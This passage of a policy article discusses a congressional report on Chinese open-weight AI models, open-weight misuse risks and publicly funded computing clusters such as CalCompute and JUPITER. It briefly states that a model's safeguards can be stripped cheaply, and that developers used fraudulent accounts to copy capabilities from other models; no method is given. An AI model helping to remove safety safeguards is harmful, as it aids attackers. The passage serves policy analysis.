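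The committees found that companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American ones. They compare the models' adoption to the spread of Huawei and ZTE equipment in American phone networks, which Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to replace. They think AI could be harder to remove, because people can copy, modify and rename a model and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. They also warn that Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to copy abilities from American models, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

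The report combines two concerns that need different solutions. One is that American companies may come to depend on Chinese suppliers, or use models with hidden flaws. Keeping Chinese models out of government contracts and sensitive infrastructure would help, as would a good American alternative, and the committees recommend both. In September, The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported on legislation to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

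The other concern is that criminals can use open weights for attacks. The committees say someone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model for a few thousand dollars of computing. An equally capable American open model would have the same problem, and barring DoorDash from using a Chinese model wouldn't stop criminals from downloading it. To reduce this risk, governments would have to persuade developers in both countries not to publish the most dangerous models.

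Most open models are not capable enough to justify restrictions. Restrictions make the most sense when a model gives attackers a large advantage over what is already available, and that advantage lasts long enough for defenders to benefit from the delay. Once a similar model is freely available elsewhere, withholding another one mainly hurts legitimate users.

### Public computing

Free model weights are of limited use to a university that can't afford the chips to run or study them. To address this, SB 53, California's frontier AI law, proposes a public computing cluster called CalCompute, to be established within the University of California if possible. The act calls for a detailed plan by January 1, 2027, but it didn't provide any money, and its section on CalCompute takes effect only once the legislature provides funding.

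Other programmes have more money or hardware behind them, though some of these are still plans:

| Programme | Funding or capacity |
|---|---|
| US National AI Research Resource | An expert task force proposed $2.6 billion over six years in 2023; in 2025 the National Science Foundation offered up to $35 million for an operations centre |
| US Department of Energy, Argonne National Laboratory | Two systems announced in October 2025, with 10,000 and 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips |
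| JUPITER, a European supercomputer in Germany | About 24,000 Nvidia chips and a budget of roughly €500 million |
| EU AI gigafactories | A planned €20 billion for up to five sites, with about 100,000 advanced chips each |

Funding for the National AI Research Resource has fallen well short of plans. Its pilot has given researchers computing time since January 2024, but much of that time came from existing government machines and company donations.

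JUPITER gives a sense of what public hardware could do. Each of its chips can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a training run might use 40% of that. The whole machine would then manage about

24,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 10¹⁹

operations per second. It could reach the EU's threshold for systemic risk, 10²⁵ operations, in about 12 days, and the American states' threshold of 10²⁶ in about four months. In practice many research projects share the machine, so none of them is likely to get it for that long. But much useful safety research, such as testing open models or studying their internal activity, needs only a small fraction of it.

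Companies also subsidise research. Anthropic offers up to $50,000 in credits per project through its AI for Science programme, but its limits on biology still apply. A public cluster could give scientists more independence, because a company couldn't end a project it disliked by withdrawing credits.

Public clusters might also be suitable for studying models that are too dangerous to publish. They already review researchers' applications, and could vet researchers under published criteria with a right of appeal, which neither Anthropic's programme nor the federal trusted-partner scheme currently guarantees. However, developers would have to give the clusters their model weights, and most academic computing centres would need much better security before that was reasonable.
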